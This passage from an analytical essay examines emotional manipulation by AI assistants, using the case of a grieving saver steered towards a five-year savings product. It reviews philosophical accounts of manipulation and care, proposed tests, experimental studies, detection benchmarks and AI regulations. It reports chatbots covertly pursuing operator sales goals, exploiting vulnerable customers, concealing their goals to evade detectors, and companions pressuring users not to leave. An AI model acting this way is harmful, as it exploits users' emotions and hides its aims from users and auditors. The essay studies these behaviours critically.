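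One response is that only the people who build and operate such systems can manipulate anyone. The model would then be like a forged letter, which deceives its reader although only the forger intended to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several bases for attributing an intention to an AI system: the designer's intention, the purpose of the product, the user's intention or the system's foreseeable effects. All of these lead back to people in some way. The view works well when an operator writes a sales target into the system prompt. When nobody wanted the model to steer customers, defenders of the view can say that the operator manipulated them by being careless.

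But one can say that a company should have stopped its assistant from manipulating customers only if one can recognise manipulative influence without relying on what the company intended. Klenk's account offers a way to do this, and it also covers a company that took every reasonable precaution but whose assistant still steers grieving customers. On the operators-only view, no manipulation took place in that case, even though the customers received the same replies and made the same choices as they would have if the company had been negligent.

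The two views are compatible if they answer different questions. Klenk's account can identify manipulative influence, while people remain responsible for it because a company can change an assistant and pay compensation, which a model can't do. Carroll and colleagues similarly look for intent in AI systems but insist that designers remain responsible for making those systems safe.

### Three versions of the saver's conversation

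Suppose the saver will need some of the money within two years, but the assistant doesn't ask about this. After offering condolences, it truthfully tells her that the five-year product would get one thing settled and that she wouldn't need to think about it again. She chooses the product. The assistant could have come to say this in three different ways.

In the first case, the operator earns a commission, hides it, and instructs the assistant to favour the five-year product. In the second, the operator gives the same instruction but discloses the commission to customers in a clear notice above the chat. In the third, there is no commission or instruction, and the assistant writes this way because training on customers' ratings rewarded soothing replies.

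| Account | Commission hidden | Commission disclosed | No commission, trained on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, unless the operator sincerely thinks the product suits her | Same as with the hidden commission | Only if the model can try to mislead |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
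| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under two of the accounts, no version is manipulative, because the saver thinks about her choice and nobody makes it hard for her to refuse. Anyone who believes the first version is plainly manipulative therefore has a reason to reject both accounts as complete definitions. Under the pressure account, a version would count as manipulative if the assistant added that it would worry about her until she had decided.

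The other accounts differ on whether disclosure ends the manipulation. The saver learns from the notice why the website wants to sell the product, but not that the assistant is using her own wish to sell it. If hidden influence means influence with a hidden motive, the notice ends the manipulation, but the manipulation may continue if the term refers to a hidden method. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives some reason to take the second reading seriously, since warnings and "Sponsored" labels produced no statistically significant fall in sponsored choices. On the trickery and carelessness accounts, the notice changes nothing unless it leads the operator to change how the assistant argues.

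In the third version, nobody profits from the saver's choice and nobody conceals anything, although she couldn't easily discover how training had shaped the reply. The reply is clearly manipulative only on Klenk's account, because it exists to win approval and not to show her which product suits her. But if customers also reward clear explanations of withdrawal rules, approval explains those too, and the assistant's most useful answers seem to be manipulative along with its soothing ones. Klenk acknowledges that, on this account, too much generative AI might count as manipulative.

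As a possible remedy, he suggests comparing the method a system used with the method someone would choose in order to reveal reasons. The two methods are the same for the withdrawal rules but differ for the soothing reply, because anyone trying to show the saver her reasons would first ask when she might need the money. The results are sensible in both cases, but the comparison changes the account by making the verdict depend partly on the influence's content. Gorin's politician, who uses the arguments an honest candidate would use, may therefore no longer count as a manipulator.

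On this test, the saver has much the same complaint in all three versions, which is that the assistant used her wish to argue for a product without finding out whether it suited her. In the first version, she can also complain about the hidden commission. According to Sophie Gibert, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes an independent right, such as a customer's right to know who is paying her adviser. On that view, the assistant in the third version may not wrong the saver at all, even though she ends up with the same unsuitable product.

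### What care adds

An assistant can avoid manipulating people without caring about them. A page that listed both interest rates and both sets of withdrawal rules wouldn't manipulate anyone, but the saver reading it wouldn't be asked whether she would need the money before the five years were up.

In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that something is good for a person if it is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares for her, for her own sake. The phrase "for her own sake" excludes much of the goodwill that businesses show their customers. A company may sincerely want its customers to feel better because contented customers come back. If unhappy customers came back more often, the company would have no remaining reason to want them happy, whereas someone who cared for a customer for her own sake would want her to do well either way.

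Darwall also distinguishes care, which is concerned with a person's good, from respect, which recognises her authority to make her own decisions. The two can conflict, so care doesn't rule out manipulation. Janice's father may love her dearly and be right about New York, but his guilt trip is still manipulative. A savings assistant designed to care for customers could similarly frighten the saver out of a five-year product that she understood and wanted. A good adviser therefore needs both care and respect.

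Care ethicists, who start from relationships of dependence such as nursing and parenthood, disagree about how much care consists of feeling. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings describes a carer as absorbed in the other person and moved to act on that person's behalf. Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) treats care as a practice as well as a disposition, with four elements: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and attending to how the person responds.

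On Noddings's description, a system without feelings can't care, and any empathy it expresses would be a pretence. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, opens with a scene that illustrates this worry. A woman confides in an old friend who has comforted her through unemployment and self-doubt. He listens patiently and answers with "measured empathy". Klenk hints that he is a machine by mentioning that he used to be oddly forgetful and shallow, but that this has been fixed. If she believes that he feels for her and he feels nothing, the friendship is based partly on a mistake that benefits the company that runs him.

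Such empathy is not always a pretence, however, because many attuned sentences are not about the speaker's feelings. "That sounds exhausting" is a guess about the user, and it can be correct regardless of who or what makes it. "I was heartbroken when you told me" is a claim about the speaker, and it is false if the speaker has no feelings. "I'm so sorry" falls in between, since people often say it as a courtesy. A developer could remove most claims about the speaker's feelings and keep the attunement.

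Careful wording that avoids claiming emotions would reduce the pretence but might not end it, since users may also infer feelings from warmth alone. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models made people more inclined to think AI is conscious, but those models had claimed to have emotions, so the trial doesn't show how much careful wording would help.

Human carers don't always feel much either. At the end of a long shift, a nurse may feel nothing for a patient and still notice that he is frightened, explain the procedure again and wait with him until it starts. Most people would call that care. A defender of Noddings could reply that the nurse's conduct expresses a lasting concern for her patients, even when she is too tired to feel it, and that a model has no such concern.

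For a model, the nearest equivalent would be a stable tendency to act for the user's good even when that means losing approval, engagement or a sale. An assistant with that tendency would ask the saver when she might need the money, even if asking lost the commission. This would mostly be caring behaviour in Tronto's sense, since the assistant would notice a need, meet it and adjust to her answer. It would be care in Darwall's full sense only if the assistant also had a concern for her, and it is unsettled whether any current model could have one.

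Taking responsibility is the part of Tronto's account that a model is least able to fulfill. If the advice turns out badly, the saver can't hold the assistant to account, so the operator would have to answer for it.

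## Tests that could tell care from manipulation

An outsider can't see whether an assistant has a stable tendency to act for the user's good. But researchers can set up situations where care and manipulation should lead to different behaviour, and record what the assistant does. For example, a customer might turn down the product or learn what the assistant is trying to achieve. An assistant could pass any one of the five tests below and still steer people, so a sound verdict needs several.

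### Changing the customer's decision

If an assistant's warmth serves a sale, it should drop when the sale falls through. To check this, researchers could write pairs of conversations that are identical until the saver chooses the five-year product in one and the easy-access account in the other. Raters would then score the warmth of the assistant's next reply from 0 to 100, with the product names blanked out. The scores below are invented.

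| Pair | System A, five-year | System A, easy-access | System B, five-year | System B, easy-access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 76 | 86 | 70 |
| 2 | 82 | 83 | 88 | 75 |
| 3 | 74 | 70 | 81 | 72 |
| 4 | 80 | 81 | 90 | 69 |
| 5 | 76 | 75 | 85 | 74 |
| Mean | 78 | 77 | 86 | 72 |

System A is 1 point cooler on average when the customer turns down the five-year product. The margin of error is about 2.6 points, so this could easily be chance. System B is 14 points cooler, with a margin of about 6. An ordinary empathy test would miss B's drop in warmth because it averages over all the replies. B would even look kinder on that test, scoring 79 to A's 77.5.

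B may be cooler to customers who avoid a firm commitment, regardless of the commission. Researchers could check by moving the commission to the easy-access account and running the pairs again. Suppose B is now 12 points warmer to customers who choose easy access. If the product adds p points of warmth and the commission adds c, then p + c = 14 and p − c = −12. This gives c = 13 and p = 1, so the commission accounts for nearly all of the original gap.

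*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* used a related design but varied what customers disclosed instead of what they decided. With no goal set, the researchers asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, then made the other option the operator's goal. They also paired messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." For one model, GPT-5.4-mini, a sales goal increased exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points less for customers with money worries than for those without. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. A caring assistant would behave this way, but the model still pushed the operator's goal in 31 per cent of its replies overall.

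A system can pass this test because its operator wants repeat business and so has a reason to be gracious to customers who say no. It can also pass if it does all its steering before the customer decides. A caring adviser might fail by sounding less cheerful after hearing a bad decision. The test therefore works best with customers whom both products would suit about equally well.

### Telling the user the goal and the method

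If manipulation is hidden influence, it should weaken when people learn what was hidden. Experimenters have found very different results for two kinds of disclosure: AI labels, which tell people that a machine wrote the text, and disclosures of intent, which tell them what the machine is trying to make them think or do.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although almost everyone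 who saw the AI label believed it.

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier findings on labels were mixed. In one experiment, people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments were labelled as human-written. But people can judge an argument to be weak and still be moved by it, so this finding doesn't contradict the null result on attitudes.

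*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, which followed the information prompt from *Levers*. A third saw no disclosure, a third saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal.

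| Disclosure | Average change towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Disclosing the intent and instructions reduced the chatbot's influence by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3).

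This result also shows a weakness in the test. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, not sympathy, and disclosure still halved its influence. People may discount sound evidence when they learn that a campaign selected it, so a fall after disclosure doesn't show that the persuasion worked through feelings or relied on bad arguments. We also can't count the remaining 6.3 points as honest influence, because people can recognise a tactic and still fall for it.

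*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* comes closer to studying emotional manipulation. Its 488 participants sought everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then marked its tactics and explained the hidden incentive on request. The beliefs of participants who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

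The reduction is large, but participants may have guessed from the warnings which answer the researchers expected. Every participant also had a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would have turned people against good advice. A fairer test would attach the same disclosure to an honest assistant and a covert one, then compare how much influence each lost. It would also disclose the method separately from the commercial motive, since the labels in the e-book experiment revealed only the motive.

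### Taking out the warmth

A reviewer can remove the emotional language from a reply and see what argument is left. Ibrahim and colleagues published a prompt for adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while preserving every factual detail. A reversed prompt would delete these additions and leave everything else unchanged.

With the warm language removed, one of the two replies to the saver becomes "The five-year product would settle the matter." Either account would do that, so the reply gives her no reason to lock her money away. The other becomes "The easy-access account would settle the matter for now, and you could change your mind in the spring," which still gives her a reason to choose that account.

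Reviewers have good reason to read the plain version. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people were worse at detecting fallacies in arguments that a language model had given an emotional framing. Their accuracy fell by 5.5 per cent in relative terms, and their score for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5 per cent. They often didn't notice the emotion, and they rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing.

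Researchers can also remove the emotion from the user's message and run the model again. If the assistant recommends the five-year product only when the saver mentions her husband's death, her grief has changed the advice. But the advice sometimes should change, since a good adviser may suggest waiting if a customer lost her husband five weeks ago and is sleeping badly. An assistant that ignored her grief would pass the test, so reviewers also have to judge whether any change favours her or the operator.

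Reading the reply alone can also mislead, because the same words can exploit one customer and not another. "You won't have to worry about this again" is ordinary sales talk to a calm customer, but it uses an anxious customer's distress to persuade them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* replaced customers' disclosures with their opposites, left the replies unchanged and had two language models judge them again. In 4,226 cases, the reply counted as exploitative with one disclosure but not with the other. Removing warmth won't reveal an omission either, because a reply that never mentions the withdrawal rules is just as incomplete when it sounds cold.

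### Asking again after time and full information

Someone who has been helped should still approve once she knows exactly how it was done. Approval given before then is weak evidence, because most participants in earlier experiments described agents that covertly steered them as helpful. A better test would be to wait some months, tell the saver about the commission and the assistant's instructions, and then ask whether she endorses both her choice and the way the assistant influenced it.

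*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* includes a short version of this procedure. Ratings fell in both groups when participants rated the advice again after learning about the manipulation. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people who had seen no warnings, for whom the manipulation was news. But the second rating came minutes after the first, so the comparison can show the effect of the information but not of time. Hearing the word "manipulative" might also lower people's opinion of sound advice.

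An influence can shape the approval used to judge it, which is the harder problem. After two years of hearing that peace of mind matters more than access to her money, the saver may sincerely agree. She may also approve of the five-year product because she can't get out of it and would rather not regret it.

Random assignment can help show whether people's later approval is evidence that they were steered well. Suppose researchers steer half of a group of savers towards the five-year product and half towards easy access. A year later, 80 per cent of each half say they were steered in the right direction. If the savers had similar needs, the two halves can't both be right, so their approval would mostly show that people come to like what they have.

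Another safeguard is to ask people beforehand how they want to be advised. The saver might say that she wants to hear the main drawback of anything she is offered, and that nobody should hurry her. Researchers could later judge the conversation by those standards. The conversation itself can't have influenced them, but an assistant she has used for years may have. People also sometimes resent good advice, so their disapproval doesn't prove manipulation.

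### Trying to leave, disagree or turn to someone else

An assistant that cares about a user should not make it hard for her to stop talking to it. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in companion apps by saying goodbye and recording the replies. Researchers could use the same method to test how an assistant responds when a user resists its influence in other ways, such as by rejecting its advice or saying she would rather ask her sister.

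A goodbye test covers only users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports a preliminary study in which users said goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent on the wellness app Flourish. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of users said goodbye in the longest ones. The test is therefore most relevant to the heaviest users of these apps.

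Benchmarks for companion systems extend the idea beyond farewells. *INTIMA* (2025) has categories for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company and for replies that try to keep the user engaged after her question has been answered. It counts encouraging the user to seek real-world support as maintaining a boundary. *CompanionBench* (2026) scores boundaries from 1 to 10 and gives its lowest mark both to replies that foster dependence and to cold, bureaucratic refusals. It gives top marks to replies that hold a boundary warmly, without promises such as "I'll always be here". This scoring is useful because it doesn't penalize warmth itself.

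Short audits might miss behaviour that users report. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman described a companion that objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it begged her not to leave and mentioned self-harm and suicide. Another user had built the character from a figure in a novel who had a mental illness, so the behaviour may have come from the role rather than an attempt to retain customers. Such accounts can't show how common the problem is, but a test that ends after four exchanges would be unlikely to find it.

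The savings website could easily pass, since keeping the saver talking serves no purpose once she has bought the product. A caring system might fail a crude version of the test, because if someone says goodbye in a way that suggests she is in danger, the right response is to keep talking to her and direct her to help. Raters therefore need to judge whether a reply delays a user for her sake.

### Motivational interviewing as a human comparison

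Counsellors also use empathy to move people towards a goal. Motivational interviewing began as a treatment for addiction and has spread to diet, exercise and other areas of health. A trial protocol, *Comparing the effectiveness of an enhanced MOtiVational intErviewing InTervention (MOVE IT)*, defines it as a collaborative, goal-oriented style of communication with particular attention to the language of change. The counsellor asks open questions, affirms, reflects and summarises to draw out the client's own reasons for changing "within an atmosphere of acceptance and compassion".

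Motivational interviewing can change behaviour. *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach* cites a Cochrane review in which it significantly reduced drinking and did at least as well as the other treatments studied. The MOVE IT protocol cites four randomised trials on diet and exercise with an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered moderate. But in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018) reviewed existing reviews because it was unclear whom the method helps most. The trials tested the whole method, so they don't show how much its empathy contributes.

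*Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors* describes a study of what counsellors said just before adolescent clients began to talk about changing. Statements that emphasised the young person's autonomy were more likely to draw out such talk, while affirming statements were the least effective. Respect may therefore matter more than approval. However, the finding is an association, and clients who talk about changing may not change.

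Critics worry about how counsellors choose what to reflect. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of how vets use motivational interviewing, calls the method deliberately directional because the practitioner listens selectively for talk of change and reinforces whatever favours the target behaviour. Black and Forsberg, whose argument appears in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, suggest that selective reinforcement may influence behaviour even when what it reinforces isn't one of the person's core values. It could distort a decision by playing down good reasons against the favoured choice.

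One reply is that the method often fails even when skilled people use it, which suggests that it works only when people already have some motivation to change. The end-of-life paper concedes that this doesn't settle the matter. Frauds fail too, and that doesn't show that the people they deceive wanted to be cheated. The paper also notes that it is hard to tell whether someone was manipulated without knowing what she valued beforehand.

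Defenders also appeal to the spirit of the method. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* warns that counsellors who use it to get patients to comply may reduce it to a set of techniques, or even manipulations. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method, reject this use. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* predicts that pressuring patients in a controlling way to talk more about change will work less well. If this is right, counsellors have a practical reason not to push, but an operator that needs only one signature may not mind if the customer's motivation soon fades.

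A good counsellor should do well on the five tests. She can tell a drinker what she hopes for and how she works, stay kind if he decides to keep drinking, and encourage him to talk to his family. The savings assistant could use her technique without being as open. It might ask the saver what it would mean to have the money settled, then reflect only the answers that favour the five-year product. Each reflection would be accurate, so a reviewer would have to compare what the saver said with what the assistant repeated. If the saver gave four reasons for locking the money away and three against, and the assistant repeated only the four, the reviewer could see that it was steering her.

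### How well people and classifiers detect it

Detecting emotional manipulation from text is difficult even for people who know what to look for. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies from their own manipulative agent. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). The researchers therefore had the agent record its tactics before each reply and based the warnings on that record. An outside auditor wouldn't have that record, so the large effect of the warnings doesn't show that a browser extension could protect people equally well.

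Detection works better when the question is narrower. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* tested whether people and classifiers could tell if a reply that pushed an option used the customer's disclosed situation to do so. Two human annotators had an agreement score of 0.69. The best detector trained for the task was right 79 per cent of the time from the reply alone and 83 per cent when it could also read the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

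Empathy seems to make exploitation harder to detect. With open-source assistants, the detector missed 15 to 29 per cent of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent of those to matched messages without a vulnerability. The paper suggests that comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words because both mention the customer's trouble.

Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms if exploitation is rare. If one reply in 100 were exploitative and a detector classified 83 per cent of each kind of reply correctly, then out of 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag 1,683. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be right. The detector could help select conversations for people to review, but a flag alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that a reply was exploitative.

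Working out whether an operator set the goal is harder still. The trained detectors did this well when the system prompt stated the goal openly, but fell to little better than chance when it also told the assistant to write like a neutral adviser. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56 and 66 per cent of the time. The detectors still did well when the assistant hid its goal by writing like a caring friend, but not when it gave only plain facts. A sales goal may therefore be easier to detect in warm writing than in dry writing. Training the detectors on several styles of concealment restored much of the lost performance, but an auditor can't train them on a style nobody has thought of. All these results come from single replies to invented customers.

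Benchmarks can test models before anyone talks to them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to draw out six undesirable patterns, and found them in 48 per cent of replies. That average is a poor measure of emotional manipulation because it includes patterns such as changing a text's meaning while summarising it. The most relevant category is "user retention", which means trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77 per cent of replies to the prompts for that category, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. The prompts were adversarial, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversation, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Three language models scored the replies, and one of them, Gemini, rated its own family's replies as less biased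 towards their maker than the other two did.

*CogManip* (2026) tests for 15 manipulation strategies in longer dialogues rather than single prompts. A language model plays the user and another AI judges the result, so the test is repeatable but doesn't measure the effect on a real person. The data used to build detectors have a similar limitation. Among the datasets that Shen and colleagues list, MentalManip comes from film dialogue and ChatbotManip from conversations written by language models. A classifier trained on them may learn how screenwriters and chatbots portray manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues found in a study with real participants that the number of manipulative cues doesn't reliably predict how many people change their minds.

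### Looking for a goal inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity may not solve these problems, even though a hidden goal has to affect the text somehow. The patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent emotions, not the purpose an emotional reply serves. A pattern for sympathy could be active whether the assistant was comforting the saver or selling to her.

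Researchers would also need to find a pattern that represents the sale and show that it affects the sympathetic sentences. Finding the pattern active wouldn't be enough, because a model may also represent the sale when it reads an instruction to sell and ignores it. A better test would use the method with which Kirk and colleagues adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship. If subtracting the pattern for the sale removed the argument that the five-year product would settle things but left the condolences, the goal probably shaped the argument. Research on emotion concepts is a step towards such a test, but researchers can't yet use it to tell why a model wrote a kind sentence.

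If training on customers' approval has given an assistant only a habit of soothing people, the method might find no goal, and the evidence would be in the training records. Outside auditors also rarely have access to the internal workings of commercial models. For goals that operators write down, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* proposes a simpler solution, that platforms require operators to register them. An auditor could then look up the goal instead of inferring it from the assistant's expressions of sympathy.

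## How laws and developers' rules draw the line

Even if an auditor could look up an operator's goal, someone would still have to decide whether pursuing it through sympathy broke a rule, and existing rules differ. The European Union bans manipulation by AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. California and New York mainly require companion chatbots to identify themselves as machines and to respond to talk of suicide, while China regulates emotional dependence directly. Some developers' own rules forbid manipulation even when the harm is small, but customers would find them hard to enforce.

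### The European ban, condition by condition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including manipulative techniques (point (a)) and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities (point (b)). Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads both points. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

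Point (a) has four conditions, and a practice must meet all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
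4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The savings website meets the first condition because it uses an assistant. The developer of the underlying model has duties too. The European Commission expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. Research before release is exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not, so the website couldn't use the exemption to test soothing replies on its customers.

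On the second condition, the Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy. Such techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. The ban covers influence that people notice but can't resist, as well as hidden influence. Sympathy alone would not qualify, but using the saver's wish for closure to sell her a five-year product might, especially if the operator had told the assistant to do it.

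The third condition depends on what the saver knew. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour. If the assistant never mentioned the withdrawal rules, she would lack some of that knowledge, even if everything it said was true. The influence must be substantial, but an authority only has to show that it was likely to distort decisions. Authorities usually assess this for an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a particular person when the manipulation is personalised.

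Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Commission's criteria include how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the person is. The saver's money is locked away for five years and the lock is hard to undo, but she keeps the money and earns slightly more interest. If the lock forced her to take an expensive loan to repair her roof, the harm might be significant. The number of people affected also counts, but the effect on each person must still be significant, so the ban might not cover a website that left 100,000 customers slightly worse off. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so the saver may have a better case under it against a hidden commission.

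The guidelines describe one companion app that the ban covers and one that it does not. The first, an example of psychological harm, uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicide. The second uses human-like design and emotion-sensing technology to engage users more, but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A provider may not know at first which example fits its app, because attachment can take weeks or months to develop.

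### Grief and the protected vulnerabilities

Point (b) protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says "grievances or loneliness" are not covered because anyone may experience them. The same reasoning seems to exclude bereavement, but temporary unemployment and heavy debt may qualify.

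In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, open-source models pressed some customers harder, including people who were grieving or under financial strain. Point (b) might protect some of those under financial strain. People who were only grieving would have to rely on point (a), which can cover the exploitation of other vulnerabilities if the practice meets all its conditions. This leaves a gap in point (b), the stronger protection, because an assistant can often recognise loneliness or grief from a single message but may never learn a customer's age or income.

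The Commission's guidelines are more specific about children. They describe a system that simulates human emotional responses and so fosters unhealthy attachment, distorts children's understanding of real relationships and manipulates how long they keep using it. Even for children, the Commission distinguishes harmful designs from legitimate efforts to engage users.

### Lawful persuasion and therapeutic use

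Persuasion may lawfully appeal to emotion. The European Commission says it should also be open about the system's objectives and functioning, give relevant and accurate information, and let people weigh that information for themselves. One of its examples of persuasion is a company that analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to improve its support. Its contrasting example of manipulation is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions so that it can offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

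A savings website that disclosed its commission would fall somewhere between these examples, because the notice would reveal the financial motive but not the method of persuasion. That notice might not satisfy the requirement to be open about how a system works. An AI label does not resolve the issue either, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a label alone did not weaken a chatbot's influence.

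Under the AI Act's ban, even subliminal techniques may be lawful in psychological therapy if the provider follows the applicable law and medical standards, including by getting the patient's explicit consent. The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards giving up smoking. It doesn't mention consent in this example, but it considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Many philosophers would still call the chatbot manipulative, but the Act doesn't prohibit manipulation that is unlikely to do significant harm.

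Calling a chatbot therapeutic doesn't exempt it. The guidelines also describe a chatbot that supports people with mental disabilities but exploits their limitations to sell them expensive medical products.

### A short enforcement record

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. The forum says they became enforceable in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

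Many countries were also slow to prepare. EU members had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The lack of cases in that period is therefore weak evidence that companies complied. Going by the Commission's start date, enforcement was only two months old in early October 2026, too recent to show how authorities will treat emotionally responsive assistants.

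### Companion laws in California, New York and China

California came close to regulating emotional manipulation by name. An analysis of the July 2025 draft of California's *SB 243* (2025) describes a duty to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that "manipulate users emotionally". The draft would also have required chatbots to disclose that they were artificial before every interaction and every three hours during long ones. By September, the Legislature's analysis described a narrower disclosure duty that applied when a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

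The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, doesn't include the clause on emotional manipulation. According to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, the final law requires protocols against suicide-related content, extra protections for minors and annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and it makes violators civilly liable. A companion chatbot can still beg an adult not to leave after telling them that it is a machine.

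New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. The companion must also remind users that they are talking to AI, at the start of a session and every three hours, the Rockland County Business Journal reports. The law does not limit emotional dependence or regulate how a companion responds when a user says goodbye.

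One criterion for a companion in the New York State Legislature's *Definitions* is that the system asks emotion-based questions without being prompted. But both states exempt chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so neither law is likely to cover the savings assistant.

China's measures, issued on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, focus on the relationship between the user and the AI. They apply to public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first Chinese rules to treat inducement by human-like AI as the core risk. Providers must take measures against addiction, carry out safety assessments and give minors and elderly users extra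 protection, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, as described by Digital Policy Alert (2026), requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit. This comes closest to addressing the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. But an app could have an obvious exit button and still show users messages urging them to stay when they try to leave. Regulators would have to decide whether such messages make leaving inconvenient.

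Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas on the day the measures took effect, ten days after announcing the closure. The closures show that the measures changed what companies offered, but not that the remaining services create less dependence. They may also have hurt users who were already attached to a persona.

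China's measures probably wouldn't cover the saver's single conversation because it isn't a continuing emotional relationship. Of the laws compared here, only the EU's is likely to cover her case, but she may not be able to show enough harm.

### What developers require of their own models

*Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, has a broader rule against manipulation. It says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules apply whether or not the manipulation causes significant harm. They would rule out presenting the saver's wish for closure as a reason to choose a five-year product, since the wish is real but doesn't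 favour that product.

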